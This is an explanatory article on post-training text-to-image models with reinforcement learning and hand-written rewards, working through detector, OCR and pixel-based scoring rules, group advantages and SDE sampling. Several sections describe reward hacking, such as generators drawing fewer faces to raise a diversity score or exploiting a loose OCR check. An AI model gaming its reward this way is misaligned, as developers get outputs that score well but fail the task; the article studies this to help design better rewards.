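# Fine-tuning image generators by reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards, and reward hacking

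## Two ways to train an image generator further

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers usually train one in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns as much as possible about the visible world from a huge, loosely filtered collection of captioned pictures. Post-training is much shorter and narrows the output towards pictures that people want. In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) say that post-training can be guided by either a carefully chosen set of pictures or a score that comes from outside the model.

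In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model further to reproduce a fixed set of example images from their prompts. In online reinforcement learning (online RL), the current model generates new images, a program scores each one, and developers use the scores to update the model. The program can be a rule written for one task, such as counting the objects in the image and comparing the count with the prompt.

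### From noise to picture

Both methods adjust the same network. Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models, a close relative that Lipman (2022) introduced in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. Both kinds of model start from random noise and remove it over many small steps. Rectified flow, a popular version of flow matching, joins each picture to its noise by a straight line. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, showed that rectified flow works at scale.

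Training goes like this. Take a picture x₀ and an equally large array of random numbers x₁, and mix them:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the prompt c. It has to predict the velocity v, meaning how the mixture changes as t grows. On a straight line the velocity is the same everywhere, namely x₁ − x₀, so the flow-matching loss is just the squared error of that prediction:

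L = E ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

where E stands for the average over pictures, noise draws and values of t. For a single pixel with brightness 0.2 and noise value 1.0, the half-way mixture is 0.6 and the right answer is 0.8. Going back half a unit of t at that velocity gives 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, the original pixel.

When the model generates an image, there is no original to recover. Many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, and the squared error is smallest when the network predicts their average. Early on that average is a blur, so going from noise to picture in a single step would produce a blur too. The sampler therefore takes a short step, xₜ − Δt · v, runs the network again on the slightly cleaner result, and repeats. Broad layout settles first and fine detail last. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 40 such steps by default. At any step, xₜ − t · v gives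 an estimate of the final picture. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses this estimate to see where a half-finished image is heading.

Usually, x is a compressed representation of an image rather than its pixels. Esser and colleagues run the whole process in a representation from a separate network, which turns the result into pixels only at the end. A scoring rule that needs a proper picture can be applied only after that step.

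This loss averages errors over the whole array, so it gives no special weight to the things a person would check first, such as whether there is an extra giraffe. According to the survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (Liang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), the main reason for using reinforcement learning is that losses of this type often correspond poorly to how good a picture looks or whether it matches its description.

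### Four giraffes

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of the same name that applies online RL to flow-matching models. One of its example prompts is "a photo of four giraffes". The starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, got the number right only about half the time on prompts that asked for two, three or four of something.

With SFT, the developers collect pictures of four giraffes and continue training with the loss above. Each training step supplies a correct velocity for every value in the array. These velocities reflect the number of animals, but also their legs, their coats, the light and the grass, and nothing marks the number as what the developers want to teach. If all the collected photographs happen to show giraffes at sunset, the training also makes the model more likely to generate sunsets.

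Online RL trains on the model's own pictures instead of photographs. The model makes a batch of pictures for the prompt (24 in the Flow-GRPO experiments), an object detector counts the giraffes in each, and a rule turns the count into a score. Pictures with four giraffes score higher than pictures with three, and the update makes the denoising steps behind the higher-scoring pictures more likely. The model gets only one number per picture, and isn't shown a correct picture or where the missing giraffe should stand. If all 24 pictures contain three giraffes, they all score the same and the model learns nothing about counting from that round. The advantage of online RL is that the feedback always concerns the model's current mistakes, since each new batch comes from the latest version.

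In *DPOK*, an early study of online RL for diffusion models, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) explain that supervised training imitates its dataset, while online RL looks for whatever distribution of images scores highest, which can include pictures the starting model would hardly ever have made. However, the dataset in their comparison consisted of 20,000 images from the starting model itself, with more weight on the better-scoring ones. The "SFT" baseline in *Flow-GRPO* is also fine-tuned on the best of the model's own attempts. Neither comparison tests SFT on real photographs, which can contain things the model has never managed to draw. When a paper reports that RL beat SFT, it is therefore worth checking what data the SFT used.

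The two methods also differ in how much of the image they constrain, and most of the trouble with rewards comes from this difference. McAllister and colleagues point out that the pre-training loss has a single best solution, which the dataset determines. Each training step compares the whole look of the output with real pictures. SFT keeps this loss but uses a smaller dataset. A reward constrains only what it measures, and the rest can drift. For example, four crisp giraffes and four smeared ones get the same score if the detector finds four of each. According to McAllister and colleagues, much of each Flow-GRPO update is random movement that neither helps nor hurts the score, and this adds to the drift over a long run.

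### Where the score comes from

Rewards differ in how much a person wrote and how much a network learned. Some are entirely hand-written rules about pixels, like the average brightness of the image or the share of it that is red. These rules compute exactly what their author specified, but most things people want from a picture, such as four giraffes, have no formula in pixels.

Developers write a rule that checks the output of an object detector or a text reader. The detector draws a labelled box around each object it recognises, and the rule counts the boxes or compares their positions. The text reader (optical character recognition, OCR) returns the characters it finds, and the rule compares them with the words in the prompt.

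Preference models learn what makes a picture good from people's choices rather than from rules someone wrote down. Their makers show people images generated from the same prompt, record which one they choose, and train a network to predict the choice. PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) are the usual examples, and both start from CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture and a text match.

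Other authors group rewards differently. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use only two groups, rule-based and model-based, and regard both as imperfect stand-ins for what people want. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, add a group for large vision-language models that answer questions about the image. Here, "hand-designed reward" means a rule applied to pixels or to the output of a detector or text reader.

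A detector-based reward applies an exact rule, but the detector is a trained network and makes mistakes. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which introduced a benchmark that is also a common source of rewards, compared its detector-based verdicts with 6,000 human annotations on 1,200 images. The verdicts agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector tended to make mistakes on clip art and on the colours of objects with holes in them. It also sometimes merged overlapping objects of the same type into a single box. Four giraffes, two of them overlapping, could therefore count as three, and a model trained on that reward would learn to space its giraffes out.

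A more recent audit makes the detector look less reliable. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a way of steering generators towards the prompt without retraining them, had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 of its own images that the GenEval program had marked wrong. GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct, though it is another model and not a panel of people. The audit also covered only rejected images, so it doesn't show how often the detector passes a bad one. That rate is the main concern for training, because a model can learn to produce the wrong images that pass. The 83% agreement measured by Ghosh and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because they used ordinary generated images and pictures from the web, none of which came from a model trained to satisfy the detector.

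### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the result the designers wanted gets worse. A precise definition requires two rewards: the proxy that the program computes and the true reward that the designers have in mind but cannot write down.

The first formal treatment, by Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a very high bar. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Then they show that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only when one of the two rewards is constant, which is to say useless. (A policy is whatever chooses the actions. In this case it is the image generator.)

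Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more practical definition, which He and colleagues carry over to image generators. Write J(π, R) for the average true reward of the images from model π, J(π, P) for the average proxy reward, and π₀ for the starting model. The proxy is hackable if

J(π\*, R) < J(π₀, R) for some π\* that maximises J(π, P)

Reward hacking occurs when the model that is best under the proxy is worse than the starting model under the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues add the condition that the proxy and true reward must correlate on the starting model's own behaviour. Without it, a proxy unrelated to the true reward from the beginning would count as "hacked". The starting model is a natural threshold because if training ends below it, not training would have been better. In their simplest example, a traffic simulator, average car speed correlates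 with short commutes as long as people drive normally, so it seems a reasonable proxy. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast while everyone on the ramps waits.

The giraffe counter follows the same pattern. In the starting model's pictures, four boxes usually mean four giraffes, but that correlation may not hold for the quite different pictures that training may produce.

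The definition concerns the model that maximises the proxy, but real training runs stop well before that point, so a hackable reward can still improve the model. The definition also treats the true reward as one number. If training takes counting from right half the time to nearly always right but leaves the coats looking like plastic, whether the result is "worse than the starting model" depends on how much the developer cares about the coats.

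### Correct, real and attractive

It is better to treat task correctness and perceived realism as separate qualities. Task correctness is whether the image satisfies the checkable demands of the prompt, such as counts, positions, colours or exact text. Perceived realism is how real and free of visible defects the image looks to people. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, an image of four giraffes with five legs each is correct but unrealistic, while an image of three perfect giraffes is realistic but incorrect. Detector rules measure only correctness. *DynEval* (2026), a newer evaluation model, scores image quality separately because equally correct images can differ greatly in appearance.

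Realism is also distinct from attractiveness. Hong and colleagues trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, with HPS as the reward and got 0.45 for realism and 0.61 for aesthetics on a benchmark that scores the two separately. When they added a second reward that penalises visible defects, realism rose to 0.58 and aesthetics fell to 0.55. *Guidance Matters* (2026) tested preference models on both real and generated images and found that, for most prompts, their scores rose with colour saturation. Although a high PickScore or HPS is evidence that people would like an image, it is only weak evidence that they would take it for a photograph.

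These are the metrics that turn up most often, whether as rewards or as checks on the result:

| Metric | What it computes | What it mostly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | How often a detector finds the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt | Task correctness |
| OCR accuracy | How closely the text in the image matches the text in the prompt | Task correctness |
| PickScore | Which image people would choose, from CLIP tuned on human choices | Preference |
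| HPS | The same idea, trained on other preference data | Preference, with a lean towards vivid colour |
| ImageReward | Human preference, from a different vision-language network | Preference, including match to the prompt |
| Aesthetic Score | How attractive the image is, without regard to the prompt | Attractiveness |
| DeQA | How much distortion and damaged texture spoil the image | Visible defects |
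| UnifiedReward | An overall grade from a large vision-language model | Quality and match to the prompt together |

Many results depend on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 short prompts built from templates, covering 80 everyday kinds of object and counts up to four. An image passes only if everything in the prompt is right. In 2023 the best open model passed 61% of the time. By 2026, *GenOlympiad* (2026) describes the benchmark as saturated at around 90%, and *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) lists GPT-Image-2 at 0.89 but prints the scores for reference only, because they match human preference poorly. Liu and colleagues raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95 by training it on GenEval-style prompts with GenEval's own checks as the reward. Its higher score than GPT-Image-2 is good evidence that this modest 2024 model learned the task, but no evidence that it became the better image generator.

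## Writing the reward

A reward is usually a short program that takes an image and its prompt and returns a number. One of the first rewards for diffusion models ignored the prompt. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, presented an early online RL method called DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) and tried it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a reward for compressibility:

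r = −(file size in kB when the image is saved as a JPEG)

The reward is the negative of the image's JPEG file size in kilobytes, so an 80 kB image scores −80 and a 30 kB image scores −30. JPEG needs more bytes for fine texture than for smooth areas, so a plain background scores better than grass. Removing the minus sign rewards incompressibility instead. Each prompt named only an animal.

This reward is good for testing a training method because it takes very little compute and contains no learned part that could make mistakes. It also has little to do with making a good picture, since a blank grey rectangle would score higher than any picture of an animal. Black reports that the model eventually destroyed all meaningful content under each of the four rewards in the experiments. verl-omni's *Reward Interface*, documentation for a 2026 training library, still lists JPEG compressibility as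 a built-in scorer, presumably because it quickly shows whether a new training setup works at all.

### Counting and placing objects

For prompts like "a photo of four giraffes", Liu and colleagues compare the number of objects the detector found, N_gen, with the number in the prompt, N_ref:

r = 1 − |N_gen − N_ref| / N_ref

Suppose the model makes six images for this prompt:

| Giraffes found | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
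|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The error is relative to the number requested, so one missing giraffe lowers the score by 0.25 when the prompt says four and by 0.5 when it says two. One extra giraffe lowers it by the same amount. When the prompt says four, an empty savannah scores 0, the lowest possible score for too few giraffes, but a picture with twelve scores −1. One such picture pulls down the average for its batch and makes mediocre images look good by comparison. A developer can set a floor at 0, but then the model gets no credit for reducing the count from twelve to eight, because both score 0.

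For prompts that specify position or colour, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", the reward has two parts. An image gets the first part if it contains the right number of objects, and the second if the position or colour is also correct. If the first part were worth 0.5, an image with a bench on the wrong side of a bear would score 0.5, and an image with only a bench would score 0. Checking the count first makes sense because relative position can be judged only when both objects are present. The partial reward also helps early in training, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially got only 24% of the position prompts fully right.

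### Text on a sign

Liu and colleagues reward written text by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. If N_e is the edit distance between the text in the image and the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text, then

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

A sign that reads "OPEN DALY" instead of "OPEN DAILY" is missing one of ten characters, counting the space, so it scores 0.9. Here the score can't go below 0, so a sign full of gibberish scores 0 however long it is.

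The model trains on the code behind a formula like this, and the code can differ from the formula in important ways, so anyone who reuses a reward should read both. Pref-Restoration's *ocr.py*, a copy of the Flow-GRPO text reward in another project's repository, removes spaces and ignores capitals before comparing. "OPEN DALY" then has one error in nine characters and scores 0.89, and "open daily" scores 1. More importantly, the code gives a score of 1 whenever the requested text appears anywhere in the text read from the image. A sign that says "OPEN DAILY" three times therefore scores 1, as does a sign that says "START" when the requested text is "ART". The code also compares the image only with the first quoted string in the prompt, so a second sign would go unchecked.

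### Prompts that start from a picture

All these prompt-based rules depend on a detector or a text reader. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) use neither in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*. Their method, Verifiable Visual Rewards (VVR), uses prompts about coloured circles, squares and triangles on plain backgrounds. These scenes are simple enough for ordinary code to check the pixels.

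Combining demands at random would produce impossible prompts. For example, "A contains B", "B contains C" and "C contains A" are fine in pairs but contradictory together. The VVR generator avoids this by creating a scene first and then writing a prompt to describe it.

One example starts with a white canvas of 512 × 512 pixels. The scene generator places three cyan circles, two yellow squares and two pink triangles on it, each at a known position and size. It then goes through a library of 46 constraint types and lists the constraints that are true of this scene. Nine give the colour, shape and count of each group. Another fifteen compare the groups or describe their arrangement: there are more circles than squares, all the circles are left of all the squares, the triangles share a row, and so on. To keep out borderline cases, the generator lists a directional constraint only if the groups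 are at least 16 pixels apart, although the verifier requires only 12 here.

Next, the generator chooses up to four of the additional constraints. Any selection can be satisfied, because the original scene satisfies all of them. Templates turn each constraint into a phrase. The longest prompt from this scene specifies equal numbers of yellow squares and pink triangles but doesn't give the number of squares, so the image model has to infer that it needs two.

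Finally, the generator draws the scene and runs the verifier, the program that will later score the model's images. The verifier must accept the drawing. The generator then changes one constraint, for instance from "the triangles share a row" to "the triangles do not share a row", and the verifier must reject the same drawing. The generator discards the task if either check fails, and it also removes duplicates.

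The model never sees the original scene and does not have to reproduce it. Any image that meets all the constraints gets full marks.

### From pixels to a verdict

To find the shapes, the verifier first takes the median colour along the edge of the image as the background, then sorts the remaining strongly coloured pixels into eight fixed ranges of hue. After some cleanup, it treats each connected patch of one colour as a candidate object. It classifies each patch as a circle, a square or a triangle, whichever is closest, using measurements of its outline such as its width relative to its height and how much of its bounding box it fills. If a patch has about twice the area of a single object, the verifier counts it as two touching objects. This is a useful precaution because GenEval's detector sometimes merges overlapping objects into one.

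Each constraint type has its own short function, which returns a pass or fail and a partial score between 0 and 1. Take the prompt "three red circles to the left of two blue squares". The function for "left of" computes

δ = (average horizontal position of the squares) − (average horizontal position of the circles)

and compares it with a margin m. The constraint passes if δ is at least m, and the partial score is δ/m, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

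Suppose the margin is 24 pixels, the default in the code for "below". The circles' centres are 200, 220 and 240 pixels from the left edge, and the squares' centres are at 226 and 250. The averages are 220 and 238, so δ is 18. The constraint fails, with a partial score of 18/24 = 0.75. If both squares move 6 pixels to the right, it passes. If the squares are left of the circles, the partial score is 0, however far apart they are.

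Because the function uses averages, it can accept an arrangement that many people would reject. With circles at 100, 100 and 340 and squares at 220 and 240, δ is 50 and the image passes, although one circle is to the right of both squares. The library has a stricter constraint, "all left of", for prompts in which every object must meet the condition. For "below", Li and colleagues' code rejects nested objects before comparing their heights, because a small circle inside a large square can have a lower centre than the square, though nobody would call it "below the square".

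### One score from many checks

A prompt may come with a dozen constraints, and the reward has to be a single number. The all-or-nothing score is the product of the pass-or-fail decisions d, each of which is 0 or 1:

r_exact = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

One failure makes it 0. Li and colleagues use this score to report accuracy. For training they use a dense score, which gives partial credit:

r_dense = ψ × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

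Here each q is a partial score, each w is a fixed weight, and ψ (psi) is a penalty factor between 0 and 1. When the prompt contains a relation such as "left of", the requested objects carry 55% of the weight, relations 15%, forbidden content 15%, leftover shapes 10% and the background 5%. Within the 55%, getting the count right matters most.

The weighted sum alone has an obvious weakness. An image with the right circles and squares on the wrong sides would still score 0.85, so a model could do well on every such prompt without ever learning what "left" means. The penalty factor is there to prevent this. It multiplies four terms:

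- count: 0.10 + 0.90 × the average count score
- relations: 0.25 + 0.75 × the average relation score (or 1 if the prompt has no relations)
- leftovers: 1 − the number of leftover shapes divided by the number of requested objects, but never below 0
- forbidden content: the score for that constraint

These are the results for five possible images of the circles and squares, if everything not mentioned gets full marks:

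| Image | Weighted sum | ψ | Dense score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Circles left of the squares by half the margin | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Circles right of the squares | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 |
| One red circle instead of three | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Wrong background colour | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |

Putting the circles on the wrong side now removes most of the score. The relation term has a minimum of 0.25 rather than 0, so the model can still be rewarded for better counts while its positions are all wrong. ψ has no term for the background, so a wrong background colour lowers the dense score by only 0.05, even though the image fails the task. If a model trained on this reward had trouble with backgrounds, the average training score would hardly show it.

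Extra shapes lower the score sharply. A fourth red circle lowers the count score and also counts as a leftover, and the two penalties together reduce ψ to at most 0.68. Five stray shapes in this five-object scene would reduce the whole score to 0.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

Whether to use an all-or-nothing reward depends mainly on how often the starting model succeeds, since the model learns nothing from such a reward when every image in a batch fails.

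Before any VVR training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium solved 12% of the easiest fifth of the VVR benchmark and 0.35% of the middle fifth. Li and colleagues generate 24 images per prompt. If all prompts within a fifth were equally hard, those 24 images would include at least one success about 95% of the time in the easiest fifth and about 8% of the time in the middle fifth. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore waste most of the computation on the harder prompts. Partial credit gives the model something to improve even when no image is fully correct.

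The problem hardly arises for four giraffes because the starting model gets counting prompts right about half the time, so most batches contain both successes and failures. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives pictures of groups of people a reward of 1 if the number of detected faces matches the prompt and 0 otherwise. Its two starting models, Flux-Dev and Krea-Dev, already got the number right in 71% and 74% of test images.

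Partial credit can teach the model to make some incorrect pictures more often. The six giraffe pictures have an average score of 0.67. Training makes above-average images more likely, so the model learns to make more pictures with three giraffes, which score 0.75. With an all-or-nothing score, the average would be 0.33, and only the two correct pictures would be above it. The effect goes away once the model improves enough for the average to pass 0.75, because training then makes three-giraffe pictures less likely too.

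A more lasting problem is that a partial-credit score has to set how bad a wrong background is compared with a missing circle, and the model will trade one mistake for the other at that rate. An all-or-nothing score avoids this because any mistake gets no credit. Li and colleagues train on the partial-credit score and report the all-or-nothing one, which seems sensible. If the partial-credit score keeps rising while the all-or-nothing score stays flat, the model is probably gaining partial credit without completing more tasks.

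### Pixels or detectors

A pixel rule always gives the same result for the same image, and anyone can read the code to find out why an image failed. Writing the rule still requires human judgement about, for example, where purple ends and pink begins or how round a circle must be. Li and colleagues used 3,947 human decisions to set such boundaries.

To check the verifier, one person labelled 512 generated images, each testing one constraint, without seeing the verifier's decisions. Its decisions matched 454 of the 508 clear labels, or 89.4%. Agreement rose to 94.7% after the verifier was recalibrated, but the recalibration used the same images, so 89.4% is the fairer estimate for new ones. A task with a dozen constraints is more likely to include a wrong verdict, because the verifier can err on each constraint.

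GenEval's 83% is lower, but everyday objects are much harder to judge than coloured shapes. The more useful difference is that the VVR audit included images from two models that Li and colleagues had trained with earlier versions of the reward, while GenEval's figure includes none from models trained to satisfy its detector.

Pixel rules have a narrow range. VVR covers eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds. Nobody has written a function that finds a giraffe from hue and outline, so a developer needs a trained network to detect one, and any mistakes the network makes will affect the reward.

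The pixel code struggles with messy images, even in the checks it is suited to. In one example, a circle that should have been purple faded into pink. The code detected only the upper part, which looked more like a triangle, so it failed the image. A person might have accepted it. This may not matter much for training, since the developers want a cleaner purple circle anyway.

Detectors and text readers also become outdated. Li and colleagues note that GenEval 2, a 2025 successor to GenEval, replaced the detector with a vision-language model because the detector's scores no longer matched human judgement on stronger generators. Vision-language models are also replacing text readers. The recipe in verl-omni's *FlowGRPO Trainer*, last updated in July 2026, uses one called Qwen3-VL-8B to judge the text when training the generator Qwen-Image. The recipe still installs an edit-distance package,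 so the edit-distance rule seems to remain in use. A larger network should misread fewer signs, but it is slower to run and its errors are harder to predict than those of a rule about hue.

### Choosing the prompts

The same rule can teach a lot or very little, depending on the prompts. Liu and colleagues used the starting model's accuracy on each of GenEval's six tasks to decide how often each should appear in training:

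| Task | Starting accuracy | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 24% | 7 in 17 |
| Counting | 50% | 5 in 17 |
| Two objects, each with its own colour | 52% | 3 in 17 |
| Two objects | 78% | 1 in 17 |
| Colour of one object | 81% | 1 in 17 |
| One object | 98% | none |

The training prompts included no single-object prompts. When a model succeeds 98% of the time, most batches contain only successes, and the model learns as little from them as from batches of only failures. The most useful prompts are those on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

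For VVR, Li and colleagues control difficulty with a formula. Each colour, shape or exact count given to a group of n objects adds 1 + log₂ n to a task's complexity, and most relations add the same amount, with n as the total number of objects they compare. A single object with a colour, a shape and a count has a complexity of 3, and the longest prompt from the cyan, yellow and pink scene has a complexity of 27.3. For all but one of 19 generators, complexity predicted failure better than the number of objects or constraints did. A developer can therefore make a set of easy or hard prompts without first running a model on them. Li and colleagues built one training set with complexity up to 20 and at most one constraint beyond colour, shape and count, and another that matches the full range of their benchmark.

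Prompt difficulty can also change during a run. Borse and colleagues start with groups of two to four people and gradually move to an even mix of two to seven. At step t of a T-step warm-up, the share of prompts from the even mix is (t/T)^γ, with γ above 1 so that the change starts slowly. If γ were 2, the even mix would supply a quarter of the prompts half-way through the warm-up. About 4% of all prompts would then specify seven people, rising to 17% by the end. The gradual change suits their all-or-nothing face count, because a model that never gets seven faces right learns nothing from prompts that require them.

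### What the rules leave out

It helps to imagine the worst image that would get full marks. This could be the four smeared giraffes for the counting rule, or the right words on a sign floating in front of a blurred street for the text rule. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured image quality with scorers that were not part of the reward.

The VVR reward doesn't measure style. The verifier accepted a crayon drawing of an orange triangle under uneven light because the pixels were orange and the outline was triangular, and a crisp flat triangle would have scored the same. This is reasonable for the VVR tasks, since the prompt doesn't specify a style, but it also means that nothing in the reward discourages the model from losing shading or texture.

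Some omissions are hard to repair with another rule. Every VVR prompt forbids other coloured objects, and the verifier can enforce this by looking for leftover patches. This catches real mistakes, such as the vases, lemon and mug that some commercial models added when the prompt described a single circle or square on a plain background. The same rule wouldn't work for a photograph of giraffes, where grass, trees and a passing bird are acceptable even though the prompt doesn't mention them. The developer would need a rule that separates an acceptable tree from an unwanted fifth leg, and using a learned judge of quality is usually easier than writing one.

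### Scoring a group of images

Some faults show only when images are compared. Suppose a model makes 20 pictures of two friends in a café. The friends look different from each other, but the same two people appear in every picture. A rule that scores one picture at a time can't detect this repetition.

Borse and colleagues address this with DisCo, a set of rewards for pictures of several people. A face detector finds the faces in each image, and a face-recognition network turns each face into a list of numbers, so that similar faces get similar lists. The first reward looks for twins within one image:

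r = 1 − (similarity of the two most alike faces)

It uses the most similar pair and not the average, so a single pair of twins is enough to spoil a group of seven.

The second reward covers all the images made for the same prompt, 21 in a typical group. It computes the average similarity S between all pairs of faces in the whole group, then leaves out image i and computes the average again, S₋ᵢ. The difference Δᵢ = S − S₋ᵢ shows whether image i makes the group more alike or more varied. The reward is

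r = 1 / (1 + e^(5Δᵢ))

which is above 0.5 for images that add variety and below 0.5 for images that reduce it.

In a group of three portraits, two show nearly the same person. Their similarity is 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the third. The average over the three pairs is 0.37. Removing the third portrait raises the average to 0.9, so its Δ is −0.53 and its score is 0.94. Removing one of the lookalikes lowers the average to 0.1, so that portrait's Δ is 0.27 and its score is 0.21. This turns a property of the group into a separate score for each image, which the training method requires. In a group of 21, each image changes the average much less, so the scores stay closer to 0.5.

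Training with only part of the reward showed that the group reward is necessary. With only the within-image reward, the share of Krea-Dev's images in which all faces were distinct rose from 46% to 79%. But the number of different people across the whole test set stayed at 51% of the number requested, because the model now repeated faces across images instead of within them. Adding the group reward raised the number of different people to 73% of the number requested.

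With the within-image reward alone, the share of images with the right number of people also fell, from 74% to 66%. Borse and colleagues attribute this drop to reward hacking, since fewer people are easier to keep distinct. The reward depends on the most similar pair of faces, and seven faces form 21 pairs while two form only one. An image with fewer than two faces gets a fixed 0.5, more than it would get for two people with a similarity of 0.6. With the all-or-nothing face count added to both diversity rewards, 81% of images had the right number of people.

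## Running the training loop

A reward program returns one number for a finished picture. The network runs many times to produce that picture, and no single step determines, for example, how many giraffes appear in it. Training has to use that one number to change what the network does at every step.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

The usual solution treats denoising like a game with a fixed number of moves:

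- State: the prompt, the time t and the half-finished picture xₜ.
- Action: the slightly cleaner picture that comes next.
- Policy: the probability that the model gives to each possible next picture.
- Reward: 0 after every move except the last, which earns the score of the finished picture.

This makes it possible to calculate the probabilities that training needs. No simple formula gives the probability that a model will produce a particular finished picture, since a huge number of paths lead to it. A single small step is much easier. If the sampler adds a little random noise at each step, the next picture follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around the network's prediction, and its probability has an exact formula. An update can then make every step of a good picture more probable:

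direction of change = average of r × [∇ log p(first step) + … + ∇ log p(last step)]

Here r is the reward, p is the probability of a step, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise that probability. The average is over the rollouts, which are the pictures generated during training and the steps that produced them. The formula uses the reward only as a number, so the reward can come from any program that outputs one.

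DDPO, by Black and colleagues, and DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, introduced this approach to text-to-image models in 2023. The teams worked independently, but both drew on a slightly earlier method by Fan and Lee, which took its reward from a network trained to tell generated images from real ones. Black's team trained a single model on up to 398 prompts, while Fan's team mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. Both teams also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own images, with more weight on the better ones, but got higher rewards from the step-by-step method.

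### From scores to advantages

Liu and colleagues brought the idea to flow matching. The second half of the name Flow-GRPO stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method that other researchers had developed for language models. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, then checks whether each result beat the prediction. GRPO drops the second network, which saves memory, and compares each picture with the others made from the same prompt. The advantage of picture i is

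Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The six giraffe pictures had a mean reward of 0.67. The squared distances from the mean average 0.118, so the standard deviation is 0.344.

| Giraffes found | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus mean | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.17 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
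| Advantage | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.49 | 0.97 | −1.94 |

The advantages in a group always add up to 0. The picture with eight giraffes has a negative advantage twice as large as a correct picture's positive one, so it counts twice as much in the update. With an all-or-nothing reward, the two correct pictures would each get an advantage of 1.41 and the other four would each get −0.71, so the model would learn to avoid three giraffes as strongly as eight.

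Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, but late in training it can turn a small difference in score into a large advantage. Suppose five of the six pictures score 1 and the sixth scores 0.75. The sixth gets an advantage of −2.24, a stronger push than the eight giraffes got. It would get the same −2.24 for a score of 0.99 or 0, because the size of the gap cancels out when only one score differs. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a single mistake by the detector can therefore determine the whole update for that prompt.

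### Why a flow model has nothing to explore

The step probabilities require a sampler whose steps are random, but flow-matching models normally use a deterministic one. The ordinary step, xₜ − Δt · v, always turns a given half-finished picture into the same next picture. The sampler follows an ordinary differential equation (ODE), dx = v dt, and only the starting noise is random.

With a deterministic sampler, a group of 24 pictures would still vary because each one starts from different noise. But comparing them would mainly show which starting noise happened to lead to four giraffes, and the network doesn't control its starting noise. Each later step has only one possible outcome, so there is no alternative step to compare it with. Liu and colleagues add that the probabilities in the update require a lot of computation for such a sampler.

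### Turning the ODE into an SDE

Liu and colleagues add fresh noise at every step, which turns the ODE into a stochastic differential equation (SDE). Adding noise alone would spoil the picture, since the network would find more noise at each t than it learned to expect there. The step therefore has to remove some extra old noise to make room for the new. With Δt as a positive step size, the update is

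xₜ₋Δₜ = xₜ − [ v + (σₜ² / 2t) · (xₜ + (1 − t) v) ] Δt + σₜ √Δt · ε

where ε is the fresh noise and σₜ controls how much of it to add. The term xₜ + (1 − t) v looks arbitrary, but it is just the model's estimate of the original noise x₁. (Substitute xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁ and v = x₁ − x₀, and everything else cancels.) So the formula takes the ordinary step, removes a bit more of the estimated old noise, and adds some new noise.

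At t = 0.5, the pixel with brightness 0.2 and noise value 1.0 has a value of 0.6 and a velocity of 0.8. With a step of 0.1, the ordinary sampler moves it to 0.52. If σₜ is 0.7, the SDE subtracts another 0.049, giving 0.471, and then adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.221. A draw of ε = 0.5 would put the pixel at 0.582.

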